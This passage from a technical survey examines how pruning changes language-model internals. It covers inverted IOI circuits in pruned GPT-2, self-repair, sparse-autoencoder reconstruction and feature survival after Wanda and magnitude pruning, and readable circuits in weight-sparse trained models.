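The name movers and their backups now favour "John". The change in the negative name movers helps the correct answer, "Mary", although Faumi and Sumanathilaka count it as harm. These heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and after pruning their effect favours "Mary" by about half a logit. More than half of the preference for "John" comes from outside these four groups, so the inverted circuit only partly explains the model's wrong answer.

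As the share of neurons removed by size rose from 30% to 70%, the model favored the wrong name less strongly. The logit difference moved from −2.48 towards zero because the signals for both names weakened.

The inverted model has lower perplexity (74.6) than the one that lost 30% of its heads at random (140.1), although its logit difference on IOI is far worse. Checking that the circuit's heads still exist would also miss the inversion. Faumi and Sumanathilaka add that accuracy hides the failure, but this is hard to accept when the accuracy is 17.7%. None of the 12 models would pass an ordinary quality check, since even the best has twice the dense model's perplexity. The study therefore shows that perplexity can rank badly damaged models in the wrong order, but it does not show whether a circuit can invert inside a model that otherwise looks healthy.

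### Why the heads turned to the wrong name

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that the name movers still copy whatever they attend to, but the damaged residual stream sends their attention to the wrong place. They call this context poisoning, and the attention patterns support it. In the inverted model, one name mover (head 6 in layer 9) gives 65% of its attention to the two mentions of "John" and 5% to "Mary". Another (head 9 in the same layer) gives 60% to "John" and 12% to "Mary".

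Part of the cause may be the loss of the S-inhibition signal, which normally steers the name movers away from "John". When Wang and colleagues blocked that signal in the dense model, attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John". But a head that treated every mention of a name alike would give "John" only twice as much attention as "Mary". Head 6 gives it 13 times as much, so something in the pruned model must be actively drawing attention to the repeated name.

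Random head removal gives some further support to context poisoning. At 30%, it also left the name movers and backups favouring "John", though more weakly. It removes early-layer heads that direct the name movers' attention, while some of the name movers survive. Inversion therefore seems to depend on damage to the name movers' input, whether from missing neurons or missing heads.

The account of which neurons mattered is less secure, because the paper contradicts itself. Its method removes the neurons with the smallest input weights, but its explanation says that pruning removed the largest ones, which encode names and positions. If the method is described correctly, that explanation fails and the damage needs another one. Two are plausible:

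- A ranking across the whole model can take most of its neurons from a few layers, whereas the random version takes the same share from each. Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP layer is the only one GPT-2 cannot do without on IOI, so heavy losses there would be especially harmful.
- Later layers may rely on the removed neurons' average output. Mean ablation would test this.

A score below 50% is also weak evidence of an inverted circuit on its own. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model initialized from every other layer of GPT-2 and then trained to imitate it. DistilGPT-2 scored 35.2% on IOI, although none of its heads does the name movers' job. A general preference for names that occur more often would also produce a score below 50%. It might also explain some of the 1.42 logits that come from outside the circuit in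 the pruned model.

### A second circuit, and the limits of the study

The same 12 models did very differently on the task of giving a later year for the end of a war. The MLP layers do most of the computation for this task, and the dense model is right 94.0% of the time.

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by size | 66.1% | 53.5% | 17.7% |
| Heads, at random | 49.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
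| Neurons, by size | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neurons, at random | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Removing neurons deletes this computation, whereas in IOI it corrupts the input to a computation the heads perform. The same pruning can damage the circuits in different ways, so a reader cannot infer the state of one from the state of another.

These results come from two tasks in one small model, with one random seed. The seed matters most for the random removals, since a different draw of 43 heads could spare or delete the name movers. The size criterion involves no chance, so another seed would not change which neurons the inverted model lost. The largest limitation is that Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed whole heads and neurons. They did not test removing individual weights, as pruning usually does, or retraining afterwards.

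### Repair by the rest of the network

A damaged head can lose much of its contribution with little effect on the answer, because other components compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

One source of repair is copy suppression. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) identified this as the main role of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2, a negative name mover. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers promote it. If the name movers stop, the head suppresses "Mary" less, and the logit for "Mary"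 partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues traced 39% of GPT-2's repair on IOI to the two negative name movers.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, turned this into an exact account of where the damage goes:

H = D − R − B − N

The harm at the output (H) is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost (D), minus three kinds of repair: the amount that the copy-suppression heads no longer subtract (R), the net extra contribution from all other heads and MLP layers (B), and the effect of the changed scale in the final layer normalisation (N). Any of the three can be negative, in which case it adds to the harm.

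They applied it by zeroing the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. When this caused a loss of 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it lost. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was not recovered. That is a small part of its usual margin of 4.3 logits, so the average answer stays correct.

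A separate test on new prompts, with losses of about 0.8 logits, shows which kind of repair declined.

| Parameters | Lost (D) | Less suppression (R) | Other components (B) | Normalisation (N) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
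| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Repair drops sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In this test, the release of suppression accounted for most of the repair only in the smallest model, although Gupta and colleagues emphasise that larger models have less suppression to release. In the next two models, the other components did all of the repair, and the drop at 2.8 billion comes from their weaker response. Because there is only one trained model of each size, the exact point of the drop may be specific to these models.

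The largest model, at 12 billion parameters, still has backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads from adjusting, harm rose by 0.30 logits, even though all the surviving heads outside the copy-suppression set together added only 0.07. That total is probably small because some heads push the answer back up while others push it down.

Those figures come from zeroing chosen heads, and the evidence from pruning is weaker. Gupta and colleagues also removed half of each model's heads, always sparing the copy-suppression heads. When they picked random selections that included many of the most important retrieval heads, repair was positive and shrank as models grew. With more typical selections, repair was near zero, with no steady trend by model size. Removing half the heads also removes many of the parts that would have compensated.

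Quantizing the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, which leaves the heads active, gave a clearer trend. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. This supports the idea that damage shows up less in the output of small models, so a compression method that seems harmless to a circuit in GPT-2 small may harm a similar circuit in a much larger model.

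### Carrying a circuit diagram over to a pruned model

A diagram of the dense model's circuit shows where to look in the pruned copy, but each head's role needs checking again. A head can keep all its weights and still promote the wrong name, as in the inverted GPT-2. Repair can also keep the model's answer right after the heads in the diagram have lost much of their contribution, so a right answer doesn't show that the old diagram still applies. Measuring direct contributions and attention patterns on the original prompts would catch both problems and takes little compute.

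Recovery training adds another difficulty because it can move or replace parts of the circuit. DistilGPT-2 still completes the war's dates correctly 87.3% of the time, using a head in layer 4 that attends much like a head in GPT-2's layer 9. Both are head 1 in their layer, so the layer 4 head may be the original, copied when DistilGPT-2's makers dropped half the layers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that after GPT-2 learned sparse attention patterns, only 40–50% of the most important heads for these two tasks were the same as in the dense model.

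Wanda removes the same fraction of weights from every row of a matrix, so it cannot completely remove any head or neuron from a circuit found in the dense model. It is still an open question whether those heads and neurons do the same things after pruning.

The available evidence on this question is indirect. Jin, Clement and colleagues pruned models of up to 33 billion parameters with SparseGPT in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023). Recall of facts fell noticeably beyond 30% sparsity, but the models could still answer questions from a supplied passage at 50–60% sparsity. IOI also requires finding an answer in the prompt, so it may survive moderate pruning too. But the tests measured only answers, and a pruned model could reach the same answers through different heads than the dense model used.

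Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, looked at individual attention heads in LLaMA-7B after Wanda had removed half the model's weights. On yes-or-no questions, adding back part of what the heads' outputs had lost nearly restored some hand-picked heads' preference for the right answer to its level in the dense model. Other heads responded much less. The correction was the same for every question, so it may have fixed a general bias towards "yes" or "no" without restoring the head's information about each question.

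A known mechanism can also survive pruning but shift. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that after 50% pruning, a single direction in the residual stream still controlled whether chat models refused requests, but the best place to read that direction had usually moved.

The closest test of whether a dense model's circuits remain useful after pruning is Zhang's restoration experiment on image classifiers, where those circuits located the damage from unstructured pruning. Locating the damage does not show what the pruned circuit computes, and nobody seems to have worked that out for indirect object identification (IOI) in a language model pruned with Wanda or SparseGPT. It is also unknown how much self-repair to expect there, because these methods remove weights from the copy-suppression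 and backup heads as well as from the heads they would compensate for.

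## Are a pruned model's representations still distributed?

At moderate sparsity, a pruned model's features probably lie in much the same directions as the dense model's, spread over many channels. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a few active features. An SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

where x is an activation vector, σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, z holds the strength of each feature and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each feature has one column of W_dec, which is its direction in the model's activation space. An SAE for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, might have 9,216 features for a residual stream of 1,152 channels. There are too few channels for each feature to have its own, so most features must combine several.

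The basic test is to train an SAE on the dense model, prune the model, and run the unchanged SAE on the new activations. If pruning had gathered each feature into a channel of its own, the old directions would fit badly and the error would rise. Researchers usually report the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained:

E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always giving the average.

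### Reconstruction after pruning

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó ran this test on the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs that others had trained on the dense models.

| Model | Pruning | Variance unexplained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 1.1% | 64 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 1.6% | 822 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 2.4% | 34,020 |
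| | Magnitude, 50% | 7.7% | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 26.7% | 410 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 28.3% | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 37.3% | 904 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 53.3% | 303,290 |

They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their existing SAEs up to moderate sparsity. But the Gemma 3 model whose SAE leaves 2.4% of the activation variance unexplained can hardly predict text, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct the activations of a model that no longer works.

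A few very large channels may explain this. If they account for most of the variance, an SAE can score well by reconstructing little besides those channels. Borobia and colleagues put all the channels on the same scale before training their own SAEs. Those SAEs left 36.7% of the dense Gemma 3's variance unexplained, even though they used 64 features per token instead of about 11. Differences in training could also have contributed to the gap.

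For SAEs trained on the pruned Gemma 3 models, unexplained variance fell as low as 24.1%, in the model pruned to 60% sparsity with Wanda. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning made the activations simpler. But that model's perplexity was 110,751, so its activations may be simpler only because they carry less information about the text.

The Gemma 2 results are easier to trust. Much of the dense model's perplexity of 410 comes from testing on short passages. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measured 459 for the same model on separate 256-token blocks and 46 with a longer context. Pruning with Wanda to 30% sparsity raised perplexity by only 19%, and the SAE worked almost as well as before.

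If pruning gave a model new features, an SAE trained on the pruned model should fit it much better than one trained on the original. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared the two on Gemma 2 2B with half its weights pruned using Wanda. In the residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the pruned model's variance and the new one 88.3%. The gap was wider for the attention layer's output, at 80.2% and 85.9%. They also compared SAEs on the MLP output, but the model's loss without any SAE differed between the two evaluations (5.06 and 3.13), so that comparison is unreliable.

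The new SAE fit the stream better than the old one, but using its reconstruction made the model worse at predicting text. Replacing the stream with the old SAE's reconstruction raised the loss from 3.125 to 3.234, while the new SAE's reconstruction raised it to 3.297. Removing a quarter of the old SAE's weights barely changed its fit or the resulting loss.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but forced the SAEs' feature directions to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of very different frequencies, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.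 The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence that the pruned model's activations resemble the dense model's than they are evidence of which features survived.

### Why a small change leaves the SAE working

In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse an SAE can get. Suppose pruning changes an activation x by δ. The vector that the SAE should reproduce has then moved by ‖δ‖. The SAE's output moves by at most L · ‖δ‖, where L is the largest factor by which the SAE can magnify a difference between two inputs. The length of the error can therefore grow by at most (1 + L) · ‖δ‖. Averaging the squared error over many tokens gives

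E_pruned ≤ (√E_dense + (1 + L) · ε)²

where E_dense and E_pruned are the SAE's average squared errors on the two models and ε² is the average of ‖δ‖². For the output of a single weight matrix, ε² is the same damage that Wanda and SparseGPT try to limit. Pruning methods that preserve layer outputs can thus preserve an SAE's accuracy without using any information about features.

The existing error makes the SAE more sensitive to pruning. If E_dense is 1, L is 1 and ε² is only 0.04, the bound is (1 + 2 × 0.2)² = 1.96, so the error could nearly double.

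The bound is only an upper limit, and it assumes that L is finite. The Gemma 2 SAEs in the main experiments use the JumpReLU activation function, in which a feature's strength jumps from zero to a positive value at a threshold. A tiny change in the input can therefore cause a jump in the output, so no finite L holds for these SAEs.

Damage to individual layers also doesn't predict which pruning method is better for the SAE. SparseGPT changed the layer outputs of Gemma 2 2B less than Wanda did, yet the SAEs performed better after Wanda on most measures. These SAEs read the residual stream, where changes from earlier layers can reinforce or cancel one another.

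### Damage that reconstruction hides

Gupte and colleagues also tested whether researchers can still use the features to intervene on a concept. They used targeted probe perturbation, a test from the SAEBench collection of SAE tests. Researchers first train a classifier for each of several kinds of text, such as reviews of books and reviews of electronics. They then switch off the ten features that matter most to one classifier. The score is high if that classifier gets much worse while the others do not.

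The next table gives results at 50% sparsity, averaged over layers. Mistral 7B had SAEs for only three layers.

| Model | Measure | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Variance explained | 94.8% | 55.9% | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| | Targeted perturbation | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | 88.1% | 79.3% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
| | Targeted perturbation | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
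| Gemma 2 9B | Variance explained | 88.8% | 85.1% | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| | Targeted perturbation | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Mistral 7B | Variance explained | 98.4% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| | Targeted perturbation | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.040 |

On the two Gemma models, Wanda and SparseGPT lowered the SAEs' explained variance by less than four percentage points, but the perturbation scores fell by 27% to 34%, meaning that switching off a concept's features affected that concept less selectively. Magnitude pruning roughly halved the perturbation score on Gemma 2 9B and cut it by 71% on the 2B model.

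Gupte and colleagues report that the middle layers are the most sensitive to pruning. The clearest evidence comes from a test of whether switching off features can remove a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when a classifier should identify their profession. This table shows how far scores on that test fell in Gemma 2 2B.

| Layers | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 34% | 13% | 22% |
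| Middle (9–17) | 57% | 21% | 31% |
| Late (18–25) | 18% | 4% | 7% |

Other measures show the pattern less consistently. Magnitude pruning cut explained variance by 13% in the late layers and 11% in the middle ones.

Pruning changed the middle layers' own outputs least, so Gupte and colleagues think damage from the early layers accumulates there. But accumulation alone would damage the late layers most, and they have no explanation for why the middle layers are damaged most. The model as a whole improved when they pruned the early layers less and the later ones more, keeping average sparsity at 50%. Perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

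Individual features can also change considerably while the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Duan ran one fixed SAE on the same text before and after compression and measured the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models. The study mainly concerns quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, but includes magnitude pruning at low sparsity for comparison.

| Model | Sparsity | Rise in perplexity | Features with correlation above 0.9 | Features below 0.5 |
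|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 17.5% | 13% | 61.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 6% | 38.6% | 0.2% |

Most of the affected features became less accurate without disappearing. In Gemma 2 2B, only 17 of 7,144 active features fell below 0.5.

Duan's comparison with quantization gives some of the best evidence that features depend on many weights. Rounding every weight to 6 bits damaged nearly the same features as pruning did, and the two rankings of features by damage had a correlation of 0.98. If each feature depended on a few weights of its own, we might expect deleting the smallest weights and slightly changing all of them to harm different features. Any general disturbance seems to damage the weakest features most. After rounding, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak activation stayed above 0.9, compared with only 5% of those in the bottom quarter. The overlap is a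 little less striking because 6-bit rounding, like pruning, sets the very smallest weights to zero.

### Do the same features survive?

A fixed SAE can't detect features that pruning has created, so Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on dense and pruned models and compared their feature directions. They counted a feature of the dense model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The models included Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The table gives the share of features that survived, with the pruned model's perplexity in brackets.

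| Model (dense perplexity) | Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 20% | 73.2% (94) | 83.9% (286) |
| | 30% | 52.1% (333) | 66.9% (822) |
| | 60% | 1.2% (over 1 million) | 17.3% (110,751) |
| Gemma 2 2B (410) | 30% | 21.3% (2,359) | 79.4% (489) |
| Llama 3.2 1B (18) | 50% | 51.1% (2,583) | 71.1% (53) |

More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning in every comparison, even on Gemma 3 at 20% and 30% sparsity, where Wanda gave worse perplexity. Those perplexity results are unusual for Wanda and contradict the paper's statement that it gave better perplexity throughout.

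#### The problem of the shared starting point

These survival rates are hard to interpret because SAE training starts from random directions, set by a number called a seed, and these affect which features the SAE learns. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features matched. For the dense Gemma 3, the figure was 2.7%.

A pruned model cannot resemble the dense model more closely than the dense model resembles itself. The 83.9% match at 20% sparsity must therefore depend on something else the two SAEs share, most likely their starting point, since Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for comparing dense and pruned models. They instead take the large gap between the two match rates as proof that they are measuring real effects of pruning.

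Two directions can match just because they started from the same random vector. If they drift away from it in unrelated ways until each has a cosine of 0.84 with the start, their cosine with each other is about 0.84² = 0.71, which is enough to count as a match. By contrast, two independent random directions in a space of 1,152 dimensions have a cosine close to zero.

Other researchers have found much higher agreement between seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported that 30% of features were shared in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of about 75% for 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, with the same cosine threshold and number of active features as in the pruning study. The second study allowed several features to match the same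 one, but requiring one-to-one matches made almost no difference.

Short training may explain the low figures in the pruning study. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on 1.5 million tokens, while Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million and still found that feature directions tended to stay close to their random initial values.

The survival rates are still useful for comparing Wanda with magnitude pruning, since both methods' rates share the same weakness, but they are not good estimates of how many of the dense model's features survive. A better test would train the SAEs for longer, use different seeds for the dense and pruned models, and compare the result with the match between two SAEs trained on the dense model from different seeds.

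#### Rare features

Borobia and colleagues found that rarely active features survived pruning much better than common ones. On Llama 3.2 1B at 50% sparsity with Wanda, 91.3% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 22.9% of the most common fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most common. This is surprising for Wanda, which tends to remove rarely active connections. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on heavily shared weights, which makes them more vulnerable to pruning.

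The shared starting point is another possible explanation. A rarely active feature receives fewer updates during training, so it may match across the two SAEs because it stayed near the same random start in both. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite pattern in SAEs with different seeds. Features that almost always reappeared were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never did.

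Duan's results still support some advantage for rare features. The SAE was the same before and after pruning, so its seed could not affect the comparison. Common features were again more vulnerable. Rare features may really be more robust, but the shared start has probably exaggerated the difference in survival rates.

#### Survival and causal effect

Borobia and colleagues conclude that whether a feature survives pruning does not predict its causal importance to the model. They switched off single features and measured the change in the model's predictions, comparing the 100 features that matched best between the dense and pruned models with the 100 that matched worst. In the dense Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst. The difference was no more than 1.2% in any of six tests.

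The test may not have measured the effects of single features. To switch off a feature, it replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, which also introduced the SAE's reconstruction errors. These SAEs failed to reconstruct more than a third of the variance in the dense models' activations. A typical feature in Gemma 3's SAE is active on only about one token in 144, so removing it should usually change very little. The nearly identical scores probably reflect reconstruction errors common to every trial. Subtracting the effect of an unaltered reconstruction would show the effect of removing each feature.

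Gerasimov and colleagues removed many features at once and found that removing those that reappear across seeds harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing those that don't. This held even when they removed four times as many of the non-reappearing features to allow for how rarely those are active. Reappearing across seeds is different from surviving pruning, but the result suggests that a more sensitive test could give a different answer.

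### From features to circuits

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point, whereas a circuit is the series of steps that produces and uses those representations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory of superposition similarly distinguishes storing features from computing new ones. The studies of pruned models above all test how well an SAE still fits or whether its features remain, and none traces the connections between features.

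In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's pruned GPT-2, the IOI circuit is inverted and favours "John" over "Mary". An SAE could reconstruct a residual stream carrying "John" just as accurately as one carrying "Mary", so it could pass the reconstruction test even though the circuit now gives the wrong answer. Comparing which features are active on the same prompt in the original and pruned models would reveal the change, but finding its cause would still require tracing the heads and weights involved.

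The SAE studies also do not show whether individual neurons become easier to understand. They examine the residual stream and, in the 2025 study, the outputs of attention and MLP layers, but not the neurons inside an MLP, where pruning reduces the number of inputs to each unit. None of them measures how many channels each feature direction uses before and after pruning, which would test more directly whether a representation has become less distributed.

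## Do other ways of obtaining sparse weights give more readable circuits?

Other methods have produced more readable circuits in small models. Training a language model with nearly all its weights held at zero has given circuits simple enough to draw in full, which nobody seems to have achieved by pruning a trained model. Rewriting a trained model's weight matrices as products of sparser matrices also gives circuits with fewer weights, but these still contain thousands of connections.

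### Weight-sparse training

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This is magnitude pruning, which ruins many finished language models at 50% sparsity. It works here because the remaining weights keep training between removals.

All the weights start out nonzero. The number allowed to stay nonzero usually falls linearly over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. The algorithm still computes gradients for removed weights, so a removed weight can return if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. Each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to stop working. Gao and colleagues also tried L0 regularisation, the random-mask method related to movement pruning,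 and got slightly worse predictions at every sparsity.

The models differ from an ordinary GPT-2 in more than weight sparsity. Only about one in four activations can be nonzero at each point, and the attention heads are small, with 16 channels. A separate dense table stores how often one token follows another, so this information doesn't have to be stored in the sparse weights.

The main result comes from 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models of equal loss. Removing a circuit from the intact model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

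Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. The wider model has more neurons to hold separate concepts, and each neuron has fewer connections. Pruning a finished model can also reduce connections, but it doesn't add neurons.

### The string-closing circuit

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. Given code such as `print("hello`, the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. It reads the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, `("` or `('`. The circuit works in four steps:

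1. At the opening token, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects a quotation mark. It is positive for both `("` and `('`.
2. A second neuron in that layer records the type. It is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
3. At the last token, an attention head in layer 10 looks for the opening quotation mark. Its key comes from the detector neuron, and its query is a positive constant, so it attends to wherever the detector was active.
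4. The head copies the output of the type neuron to the last token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To check that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value throughout the training text. This raised the loss by only 0.000026 nats, about a sixth of the rise from removing the query.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. A person could inspect all 41 without choosing a task first. By comparison, an average MLP neuron in GPT-2 small at 70% sparsity has about 230 inputs.

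### The bracket-counting circuit and its predicted failure

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. The circuit first marks every opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 then attends equally to all tokens so far, so its output is the average of these marks, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 favours `]]` if this measure is above a threshold.

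An average depends on text length as well as the number of brackets, so the circuit should make predictable mistakes. In this illustration, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
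| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the real model, so the circuit is legible in the most demanding sense. The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may count brackets in a similar way.

The drawing of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simpler than the model. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons they left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

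They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each. They could only partly interpret the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Drori's finding that such circuits can misrepresent the full model applies here too, although the successful prediction about long lists is good evidence that the circuit behind it does not.

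### The cost of sparse training, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. An H100 graphics card performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose cores that can handle scattered weights efficiently.

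Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. They could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues hope to eventually build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

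Another possible use is to explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Training rewards three things:

- accurate translation in both directions
- correct predictions when the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes the computation
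- correct predictions when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes

"Correct" here means close to the original dense model's predictions.

A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model and test its counterpart in the dense one. Gao and colleagues took a channel that records the type of quotation mark and calculated how much its activation would change if a double mark became a single one. They used the bridge to translate this change and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, in which the model had to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`, had a weaker effect.

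These two tests show that the bridge can find directions that control the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark through the same steps. The dense model's own weights are also no easier to read than before.

### Can single weights be explained?

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. In their single-weight test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore looked for one short rule that describes where a weight matters across all kinds of text. They removed an MLP weight and gave a language model the passages where predictions changed most. The language model then proposed up to 100 rules as short Python programs, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

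To score a rule, they restored the weight only at the tokens where the rule holds and measured how much of the damage this undid:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

L_full is the intact model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 75%. A good rule must recover at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule may hold on at most half of the tokens, because a rule that always held would recover all of the damage without explaining anything.

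The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a good rule. The last column is the strictest, because the rule had to pass reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model, about 99% sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model, about 98% sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
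| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The percentages understate how much easier it would be to explain every weight in the sparse model. For every 10,000 weights in the dense model, about 150 have a reliable rule and 9,850 do not. The same 10,000 positions in the sparse model hold about 200 nonzero weights, of which 19 have a reliable rule and 181 do not. The dense model has more explained weights, but also over 50 times as many unexplained ones.

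Some of the rules divide what a neuron responds to into finer categories. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights separate numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. The method can express only rules about nearby tokens, so it would miss a weight that matters inside an open string or whenever the text is about a person. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models. A successful rule specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

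Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test a model pruned after training. Their method would work on such a model without a circuit search, so researchers could use it to test directly whether the weights that Wanda or SparseGPT keeps are easier to explain than the dense model's.

### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Wanda and SparseGPT look for a sparse matrix that behaves like the original. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), from Yan and colleagues, looks for two sparse matrices whose product does:

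W ≈ A · B

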